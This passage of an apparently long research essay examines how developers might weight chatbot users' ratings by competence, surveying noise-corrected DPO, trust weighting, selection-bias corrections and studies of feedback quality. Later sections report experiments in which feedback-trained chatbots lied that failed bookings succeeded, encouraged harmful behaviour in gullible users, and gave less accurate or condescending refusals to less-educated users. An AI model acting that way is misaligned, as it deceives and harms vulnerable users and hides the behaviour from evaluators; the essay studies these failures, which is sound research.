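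*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modeling what the evaluator believes instead. Suppose a user approves advice to install a VPN because they think it removes spyware. A reliability weight would treat this as a poor rating, but a model of the user's beliefs could show that the user wants the spyware gone. The paper relaxes the requirement that the belief model be precise, and tentatively suggests that the internal representations of existing AI models could help supply it.

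### Log-odds weights

If several people vote on whether the same answer is right, there is a best way to weight their votes. Suppose a rater is right with probability p, whether the answer is right or wrong, and raters make their mistakes independently. In the formula that Dawid and Skene's method uses, each thumbs-up multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/(1 − p), and each thumbs-down divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of

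log(p / (1 − p))

The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 0 for one who is right half the time. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all disagree with them, but not six. A rater who is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.4, so their thumbs-up counts as evidence against the answer.

These weights are optimal only under the stated assumptions. Most chatbot answers have only one rating, so there are no votes to combine. A developer could still multiply the loss by the log-odds, but the proof that these weights are optimal would no longer apply.

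### How much weight the checkers need

In the example of candid and confident answers, one rater in ten can check, and the others favour the confident style even though it is less accurate. The checkers approve candid answers 8.5 percentage points more often than confident ones, while the others approve confident answers 20 points more often. The styles tie when

checkers' share of the weight × 8.5 = others' share × 20

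The checkers must therefore carry about 70% of the total weight for the candid style to score equally well. Only one in ten ratings comes from a checker, so each checker's rating has to count about 21 times as much as anyone else's.

Few people would choose such an extreme weight by instinct, and some published methods use much smaller ones. In Huang and colleagues' method, with the strength parameter λ set to 1, a pair on which raters all agree gets less than twice the weight of a pair on which they split evenly.

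Log-odds weights can also give the checkers too little weight relative to the others if the developer measures accuracy over all answers together. With equal numbers of answers in each style, the checkers' ratings are correct 93% of the time and the others' 55% of the time. The others do better than chance only because most of the answers are right and they approve most answers. Their log-odds weight is 0.2 and the checkers' is 2.6, a ratio of 13, so the confident style still wins. The developer could avoid this by averaging each group's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The others' average is 49%, which gives them a weight of about zero.

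Large weights make the data less informative, because a few ratings determine most of the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If each checker's rating has a weight of 21 and every other rating has a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 20% of the number of ratings. A million ratings would be about as informative as 200,000 equally weighted ones. As the checkers' weight increases further, the effective sample size approaches 10% of the total, which is the share that remains after a hard cut-off.

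A large company could probably still collect enough ratings on common questions despite this loss. About 250 ratings of each style from checkers are enough to show which style they prefer, and collecting those would require about 2,500 users to rate each style. Rare subjects would be harder, since there may be only a handful of checkers.

Misclassifying raters causes more trouble. The next table shows what happens if the developer identifies all the checkers but also mistakes some of the other raters for checkers.

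| Other raters mistaken for checkers | Genuine checkers in the favoured group | Weight at which the styles tie | Effective sample size at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 21 | 20% |
| 2% | 85% | 36 | 17% |
| 4% | 74% | 133 | 15% |
| 5% | 69% | None is enough | – |

If 5% of the raters who can't check the answer are mistaken for checkers, they number almost half as many as the actual checkers, because most raters can't check. Only 69% of the favoured group can then check, and the candid style needs about 70% to tie with the confident style. Even if the developer ignored everyone outside the group, the confident style would win by 66.9% to 66.6%.

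Failing to recognise some of the checkers does much less harm. If the developer recognised only half of them but mistook nobody else for a checker, a weight of about 41 would be enough. So when shared errors are the main concern, it is better to favour a small group whose competence is well established than a larger group that probably contains most of the experts. The language models that judged shoppers' expertise from their conversations were far less precise than this example requires.

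The example is deliberately difficult because few raters can check the answer and the rest are strongly biased. If half the raters could check, their ratings would need to count only about 2.4 times as much as the others'. But the necessary weight depends on the size of the bias, so a developer can't know how difficult the real case is without gold labels.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Noise-corrected losses instead model a rater's choice as a true preference that has been reversed with probability ε. This gives the same formula as Crowd-BT, with 1 − ε in place of η.

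Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) built a version of DPO called rDPO around this idea. It assumes the same ε for every comparison and corrects the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on unflipped labels:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(recorded choice) − ε × loss(opposite choice) ] / (1 − 2ε)

An older variant, cDPO, simply trains the model to be less certain. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare both with their own method, Flipping-Aware DPO, which estimates a separate ε for each comparison. They work out how hard each method pushes the model towards the recorded choice. If p is the chance that the model gives to the recorded choice being the true preference, ordinary DPO pushes with a force of 1 − p, cDPO subtracts ε from this, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). Flipping-Aware DPO multiplies it by

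(1 − 2ε) × p / [ (1 − 2ε) × p + ε ]

The table gives the results for a label that the model doubts (p = 30%) and one that it believes (p = 70%).

| Method | Force on a doubted label | Force on a believed label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Flipping-Aware DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Flipping-Aware DPO, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
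| Flipping-Aware DPO, ε = 0.7 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

rDPO gives less reliable labels more weight because a fifth of them push the model the wrong way, and all of them must be scaled up to correct the average. Flipping-Aware DPO instead gives a label less weight as its estimated probability of being flipped rises. The weight reaches zero at 50%, and above that the label pushes the model in the opposite direction.

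Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce alignment performance, measured by win rate, by 30%. But correcting for random flips can make things worse when the real problem is shared error. Suppose the developer in the example assumes that 10% of all thumbs are accidental and corrects for this. Estimated approval rises from 78% to 85% for the confident style and from 61% to 64% for the candid one, so the confident style's lead grows from 17 points to 21. As long as ε is the same for everyone and below one half, the correction can only enlarge an existing lead.

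*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* also argues that the assumption of uniform noise is too simple for preferences about language. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports on simulated control tasks in which the chance of a wrong label depended on features of the behaviour being judged. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method learned much less well.

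Flipping-Aware DPO drops the uniform assumption, but it uses no information about the rater. It estimates ε from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how strongly the model prefers one to the other. These are reasonable clues to how difficult a comparison is. A developer could add clues about the rater, such as whether they ran the code, and the formula would then work as a competence weight.

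The method's account of noise would still fit mistaken raters badly, because Xu and colleagues attribute most noise to external causes, such as distraction or malicious changes to the labels, rather than to errors in people's decisions. A rater who believes that a VPN removes spyware chooses the answer they mean to choose. The proof that the estimate of ε converges also assumes that the model already predicts true preferences accurately, so it gives little assurance when the model shares a misconception with its users.

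### Reversing the labels of raters who are reliably wrong

A rater who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, if the developer knows which is which. Hosseini and colleagues use this in a method called TriTrust. It uses the same formula as the rater-specific temperature, except that β, which they call trust, can be negative. Training fits the trust values and the reward model together. A rater's trust rises if they usually agree with the reward model, drifts towards zero if their choices look random, and becomes negative if they usually disagree, which reverses their choices in training.

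In the first example, TriTrust could in principle recover the checkers' full 2.9-point preference using everyone's ratings. The pooled choices favour the right answer, so training would start in the right direction, and the raters who can't check would end up with a trust of about −0.3.

Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on simulated robots and walking figures. In the main experiments, three of the four simulated experts were reliable and the fourth preferred the worse behaviour. Each expert judged different pairs, so the method couldn't compare their votes directly. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time, and one trained with all experts weighted equally almost never did. When the fourth expert chose at random instead, every method learned and the differences were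 smaller.

A consistently contrary expert could be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one contrary one, the average score after 500 comparisons was 533. Replacing the contrary expert with a third random one reduced the score to 263, although the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

TriTrust cannot determine from the choices alone which experts are reliable and which are contrary, because reversing every score and every trust value would predict exactly the same choices. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust and a reward model that scores everything the same, so the majority determines the direction of the first steps. They tried every mix of reliable, random and contrary experts in a group of ten. TriTrust found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered contrary ones,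 but learned the reverse of the true reward when contrary experts were the larger group.

This property is dangerous when most users share a mistake. If raters compared candid and confident answers directly, training would at first favour the confident style, because most raters prefer it. TriTrust could then treat the raters who checked the answers as contrarians and reverse their choices, which is worse than outvoting them. A set of gold labels could show which group to trust, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest using an external anchor of this kind in future work.

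Real users are also rarely wrong about everything. The user who believes in VPNs may be right about passwords, and a single negative trust value would reverse those ratings too. In a simulation where the fourth expert gave contrary answers only a quarter or half the time, its trust value ended near zero or slightly positive. So the method would probably ignore most people with a misconception, or trust them a little, instead of turning their mistake into useful evidence. Reversing ratings is even riskier when raters judge by style. People who choose the wrong answer because it reads better will choose the right one when that reads better, and reversing their choices would then teach the model the wrong answer.

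### Training correctness separately

All these methods try to extract correctness from ratings that also express satisfaction. A developer could instead train the two separately. Users' ratings would teach the model about tone and usefulness, and tests, experts or AI checkers would teach it what is right. The simplest way to combine them is

reward = predicted approval + c × correctness

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c sets how much it matters. In the example, the average approval of confident answers is 17.1 percentage points higher and their accuracy is 10 points lower, so the two styles tie when c is about 1.7. With a larger c, the candid style wins without anyone having to find out which users can check. The model also has a strong reason to become more accurate in either style. It might even learn to give right answers confidently, which would please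 the users as well.

This arrangement tolerates random errors better than weighting does. If the checker gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, the difference in measured accuracy would shrink from 10 points to 8, and the developer would only need to raise c to about 2.1. By contrast, when the developer mistook 5% of the other raters for checkers, those raters still preferred confident answers, and no weight could correct for that preference.

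A checker with the same bias as the users would remove this advantage. Suppose an AI checker catches every wrong candid answer but misses a quarter of the wrong confident ones. Both styles would then appear right 70% of the time, and no value of c would help the candid style.

Paid annotators can also rate helpfulness and correctness separately. In HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, they rate each on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* adds their choices between pairs of answers and their reasons for those choices. Separate scales are useful because, as Hosking and colleagues found, overall preference scores under-represent factual errors. But rating correctness separately doesn't give annotators any more knowledge of the subject.

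Wen and colleagues' experiment provides some support for rewarding correctness itself, because doing so made their models more accurate. They had answer keys and full sets of tests, which are available for mathematics and much programming but not for most advice. A question about whether to confront a relative may have no correct answer to train on.

Using ratings only for tone would also discard what some users know. The survivors of abuse who worried about provoking their abuser had noticed substantive problems, as had the reader who caught a model inventing Italian comics. When a user objects to an answer they seem able to judge, a developer could send it to an expert. A mistake about the user's competence would then waste a few minutes of the expert's time, but it wouldn't directly teach the model anything false.

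Developers already separate types of feedback to some extent. At Meta, Han and colleagues scored Love reactions, helpfulness and safety separately, but the weights they reported apply to a whole type of feedback, not to individual users. It is unclear whether any developer also weights ratings from its released products by the rater's competence.

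## What is lost when unverified ratings are discarded

If a developer drops the ratings of people who couldn't check the answer, it loses most of its information about the questions those people asked. Suppose a chatbot collects 100,000 ratings, half on coding and half on medicine. People who could check the answer gave 60% of the coding ratings and 5% of the medical ones. Keeping only their ratings leaves 30,000 on coding and 2,500 on medicine, so 92% of the remaining data is about coding. Giving the other ratings a weight of 0.1 would still leave coding with 82% of the total weight.

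The 2,500 medical ratings are also unusual, because many would come from nurses, doctors and pharmacists, who ask different questions than patients do. A pharmacist may want to know how the liver breaks down two drugs, while a patient may want to know what to do after taking a tablet twice by mistake.

### Restoring the balance

Statisticians often correct unbalanced samples with inverse-probability weighting, which *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) applies to users' ratings in recommender systems. Each rating that remains gets the weight

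1 / (probability that a rating of this kind is kept)

In the example, each coding rating gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and each medical rating gets 1/0.05, or 20. This restores each subject's total weight to 50,000. But 32,500 ratings remain, and the 2,500 medical ones carry half the total weight, so the effective sample size is only about 9,200. The developer could cap the weights at 5 to make the result less erratic, but medicine's share of the total weight would then fall to 20%.

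The method fails when almost nobody can check the answers. If answers about a rare disease receive 1,000 ratings and one user in 1,000 is competent to judge them, there is a 37% chance that no competent rating exists, which leaves nothing to reweight. If there is exactly one, it has to count 1,000 times to keep the subject's original weight, so that rater's personal preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, become the standard for the whole subject.

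Inverse-probability weighting also assumes that, within a subject, the remaining ratings resemble the discarded ones. This assumption can fail, as the example of the pharmacist and the patient shows. Dividing medicine into narrower subjects would help, but each would have even fewer competent raters.

Ratings are already a selected sample because users choose whether to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of users were satisfied, while the corrected estimate was 83%. They group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations, not its share of ratings. This correction isn't enough if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate.

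Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Those counts could mean that 90% of the answers were good, and that about 1.1% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones left a rating. They could also mean that only half the answers were good, and that the rates were 2% and 4%.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on simulated ratings, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. With only vague assumptions about who clicks, their estimates of overall quality were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough figures for how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied users do, the error was 4 to 13 points. They argue that operators can get these figures from the feedback itself. This seems optimistic, because the number of thumbs-down depends on both the number of bad answers and how readily unhappy users click.

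### Does training on checkable questions carry over?

The imbalance would matter less if a model that learned to be correct on checkable questions also became more correct on the others. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and two papers from 2024 gave reasons for optimism about it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

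(score after easy data − score with no training data) / (score after hard data − score with no training data)

Hase and colleagues usually found that training a model on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard data gave. For example, if a model scores 50% on hard questions without training data, 60% after hard data and 58% after easy data, easy data has given 80% of the improvement. The researchers suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Easy data could even work better than hard data when the hard data contained more labelling errors, as is the case with users' ratings of difficult answers. The benefit seemed to decline when the gap in difficulty between the training data and the test questions was large.

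In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which are closer to how ratings are used. They trained the reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them to score solutions to the two harder levels. The scores helped models choose better solutions to the hard problems. Reinforcement learning with human supervision on only the easy problems also beat some standard training methods that used all five levels.

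Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had done on them. They then divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes left models worse than before training on levels much easier or harder than the one they were trained on.

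The disagreement may be partly about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. For user feedback, what matters is how hard an answer is for people to check, so the human measures of difficulty that Hase and colleagues used are probably more relevant. But all these studies had correct labels for their easy questions, and most of them stayed within one kind of task. Generalizing from easy algebra to hard algebra is a much smaller step than generalizing from debugging to medical advice.

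Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a misleading cue could make models worse at identifying the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

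The cue resembles a user who states an opinion before asking a question. One method was trained only on easy labelled examples, but these were statements about which of two numbers was larger, so the test was severe. All the methods were also overconfident about political claims that have no factual answer, giving them scores about as extreme as those for mathematics.

The most direct evidence on open-ended questions comes from *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), who trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. In some runs, a program or another model checked the final answer. In others, a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges.

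| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable questions also improved answers to open-ended ones, but only about half as much as training on chat prompts did. Training on chat prompts improved mathematics results almost as much as training on mathematics did. The science results are less certain because that test has only about 200 questions. AlpacaEval measures what a judge prefers, so the last column doesn't show that the medical or legal advice became more accurate.

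No user rated any answer during these runs, so a developer can discard an unreliable rating and still train on the question, using a reward model to score the answers. That would keep coding questions from dominating the prompts, but the reward model must have learned from someone's judgements of open-ended answers.

### What a rating contains when the rater can't check

Even a rating with a competence of zero can contain information about whether an answer was relevant, patronising or possible to follow. Suppose a parent asks how to get a toddler to swallow an antibiotic he keeps spitting out, and the chatbot replies with four paragraphs on antibiotic resistance. The parent may not know whether those paragraphs are accurate, but can tell that they don't answer the question. If the chatbot instead suggests a syringe, the parent can tell whether the tone was patronising and, after trying it,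 whether the advice was possible to follow.

Real complaints often concern what a particular user wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% as complaints that should. In one of the others, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. That complaint is useful for answering the user's next request, but it doesn't justify making every pasta recipe vegan.

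### Complaints and praise

OpenAI wrote in its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This can be true even if most rejected answers are factually correct. The chatbot may have misread the request, ignored a length limit or given advice the user couldn't afford to follow.

When people can't check an answer, their complaints can be more useful than their praise, as an invented example shows. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 have a fault anyone can see, such as answering the wrong question, and another 100 have a hidden factual error. Users complain about 20% of the answers with a visible fault and 1% of the rest. They praise 5% of the answers without a visible fault.

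| | Number of answers | Complaints | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Hidden error | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 800 | 8 | 40 |

More than two-thirds of the complaints point to a visible fault. Of the answers that users praised, 11% contain a hidden error, the same share as among all answers that look fine, so praise doesn't indicate that an answer is factually correct. If the developer discards all feedback from these users because they can't detect hidden errors, it loses 20 reports of faults that they could detect.

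Complaints can be wrong too, as when a user dismisses accurate information about vaccines. Refusals could also prompt misleading complaints, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and that they were no more common among responses that drew complaints.

The same study found that in conversations from LMSYS, a site where people mostly went to compare models, the requests that led to praise were the poorest in quality on average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were the best on average. A developer therefore can't assume that praise has the same value everywhere.

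### When complaints helped training

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* also tested whether the content of complaints improves a model. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that had drawn complaints, working either from the original question alone or with the complaint in view. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench.

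| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants. A model trained on answers to complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are complete. The vegan pasta example fits this explanation, since a model trained to answer the original question with a vegan recipe would learn to add a requirement the question didn't include.

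Training that simply encouraged answers users praised and discouraged those they complained about also gave mixed results. For instance, it raised Mistral's MT-Bench score but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute that such feedback is a poor signal. They planted errors in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a crucial condition from a database command. A second model then revised each answer, with or without a complaint about the error. The complaint raised the share of errors corrected from 86% to 96% for a larger model and from 43% to 78% for a smaller one. In a smaller test, saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised it by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

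These complaints were always right because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct complaint helps, but not how often users' complaints are correct. With real complaints, the share of revisions that resolved the issue rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. But a revision counted as a success if it did what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken. A human annotator also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on real data (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

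They attribute the earlier disappointing results to language-model judges overlooking the improvement. In real cases where the larger model had resolved the complaint only when shown the complaint, a strong judge preferred the successful revision just 34% of the time. This is a warning to any developer who plans to replace users' ratings with an AI judge's. But the judges' oversight can't fully explain the results in the table, because GPT-4 scored both tests and the complaints helped on one of them.

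### Whose views disappear

Removing bad labels can improve a model. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset, with those of eight reward models. For about 26% of the choices, at most three reward models agreed with the human. Some choices were plainly odd. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred the reply that suggested asking the dog. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged a model trained on a cleaned version of the data to be at least as good as one trained on the original.

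When Yeh and colleagues had three people judge a sample again, much of their disagreement came from differences in taste or in their standards for a helpful or harmless answer. A filter that treats all disagreement as error would remove these differences along with actual errors.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show that filtering raters can also shift the overall ratings in one direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For each person, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only that half makes the dataset stricter about what counts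 as harmful.

According to the paper's main text, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The effect appears smaller in the appendix, where 17 verdicts changed in simulated panels of five consistent raters and 11 changed in panels of five inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so these counts are about 11% and 7%, and the 18.6% seems to be their sum. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore seems to have changed about 11% of the verdicts, which is still a lot.

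Also, some of the excluded raters were probably reliable. Requests within a theme can differ greatly. Someone who asks which household objects people use to injure themselves may want to hurt themselves or to make a home safer. A careful rater who distinguishes between such requests will give more varied ratings, and probably a lower average, than one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous. The measure would count the careful rater as less consistent.

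Some inconsistency was real. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Comparing ratings of a repeated question is a fairer test of a rater's consistency than comparing ratings within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

Age, education, income, politics and the other traits in the study explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter would remove a more permissive view of harm without removing any obvious group of people. A filter based on competence would probably affect some groups more than others. In medicine it would favour professionals over patients, and in law it would favour people who can afford a lawyer. It might also have removed the abuse survivors who objected to chatbots' advice based on their own experience.

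## What can go wrong when expert ratings count for more

If a developer keeps everyone's ratings but gives more weight to people who could check the answer, the model may stay accurate only for those people and learn to please everyone else. Weighting also gives a small group much more influence over the model, and some people in that group may be dishonest or unaware of what other users need.

### Accurate for experts, pleasing for everyone else

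In the invented example, the one rater in ten who can check the answer prefers the candid style, which is more accurate, and the rest prefer the confident style. If each checker's rating counts 100 times as much as anyone else's, weighted approval is 68.7% for candid answers and 62.6% for confident ones, so training should favour the candid style for everyone.

Giving expert ratings more weight may not help other users if the reward model can distinguish them from experts. The model's input includes the conversation, which often shows whether the user is a pharmacist or a patient. The model can then learn that pharmacists approve of candid answers and patients approve of confident ones. Extra weight on the pharmacists' ratings doesn't correct what the model learns about patients, because the weight only multiplies the loss on answers to pharmacists.

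Suppose the reward model can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and the language model starts by using each style half the time. After training with k = 5, the language model would give candid answers to 87% of the checkers' questions and confident answers to 99% of everyone else's. Its answers would be right 69% of the time for checkers and 60% for the others, whatever weight the checkers had. Real conversations give less reliable clues about which group a user belongs to, so some of the experts' influence would probably carry over to other users.

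Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to treat users differently in this way. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now well out of date, on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

- in therapy, the user described a temptation such as gambling or drugs;
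- in booking, the user asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error;
- in advice, the user wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- in politics, the user asked a question that revealed an opinion.

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and, in the therapy conversations, to encourage harmful behaviour.

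At first, all the simulated therapy users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then limited these rewards to a minority of users they called "gameable", and gave the chatbot notes on each user that described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

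The chatbot learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When the opening messages and notes were identical, it could distinguish users only by what they said later in the conversation. It still gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

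The targeting of gameable users emerged even though 98% of users gave sound feedback, so raising the sound users' share of the weight to 99% would probably have changed little. Dropping the gameable users' ratings would remove the direct incentive to target them, but only if the developer could identify those users.

Other remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data until it made up as much as 75% of the training data, and the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one booking test the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one.

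The experiment shows what training can do but doesn't measure how often it happens. The researchers designed the gameable users to reward bad answers, and real users rate far fewer replies. Many of the simulated users also wanted encouragement, which is different from being unable to check an answer. The booking conversations are more relevant to rater competence because the user couldn't see that the booking had failed.

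### Answers that vary with the user's apparent education

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, which they called sandbagging. They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) extended the test to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than when given no biography. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the differences were smaller, and not significant for GPT-4. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It told one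 user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with less expertise may be part of the cause, because they reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They did not test this explanation. They also acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

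Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, did not find the effect. They gave six models 750 carefully checked questions with similar biographies, and accuracy was 0.1% higher for the less educated users. The two results may be compatible, because they used tests of reasoning and school science rather than TruthfulQA. A sycophantic model has more opportunity to give people the answer they want when a question involves a popular misconception than when it requires a calculation.

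Later studies found differences in both directions. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Akpinar, Lee and colleagues added a description of the user to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 3 answered 38% of GPQA questions correctly for users with high authority in the subject and 33% for those with low authority. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the figures were 8% and 10%. The next table shows how Claude Sonnet 3 and two later models did on trivia questions when the description said that the user doubted claims or accepted them without checking.

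| Model | No description | Sceptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6% | 78.3% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89.5% | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |

Claude Sonnet 3 often lectured credulous users instead of answering their questions. The gap between credulous and sceptical users had almost disappeared in Claude Sonnet 3.5, but on harder questions that model was still much less accurate for both groups than when it was given no description of the user.

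Newer models sometimes give experts less information than novices. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, using twelve descriptions of the user, and counted how many of seven kinds of information each answer contained, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of information than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.2 kinds for novices and 2.7 for experts. The models may have left out the basics because experts would already know them, but the descriptions also differed in the users' jobs and smoking histories, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

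The way people write can affect the answers they get, as can what they say about themselves. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models versions of real requests for writing help that varied in English fluency. Overall response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The models' answers reflected the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, but not its spelling mistakes.

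None of these studies shows that users' ratings caused the differences. The closest evidence comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), in which Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta studied pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They began with a small model trained on conversations that mentioned no people, then used reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. The answers became more helpful but also differed more between the two prompts in a pair. Part of the cause was the reward model, which tended to score the same answer higher when the prompt described someone white or male.

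Reward models' scores also depend on the user's state of mind. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, found that reward models scored identical answers differently depending on the user's psychological profile, sometimes in opposite directions. One model scored answers for a vulnerable user highest, while another scored them lowest. A language model trained with either reward model could learn to treat that user differently, though no developer had intended it.

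### Hiding who asked

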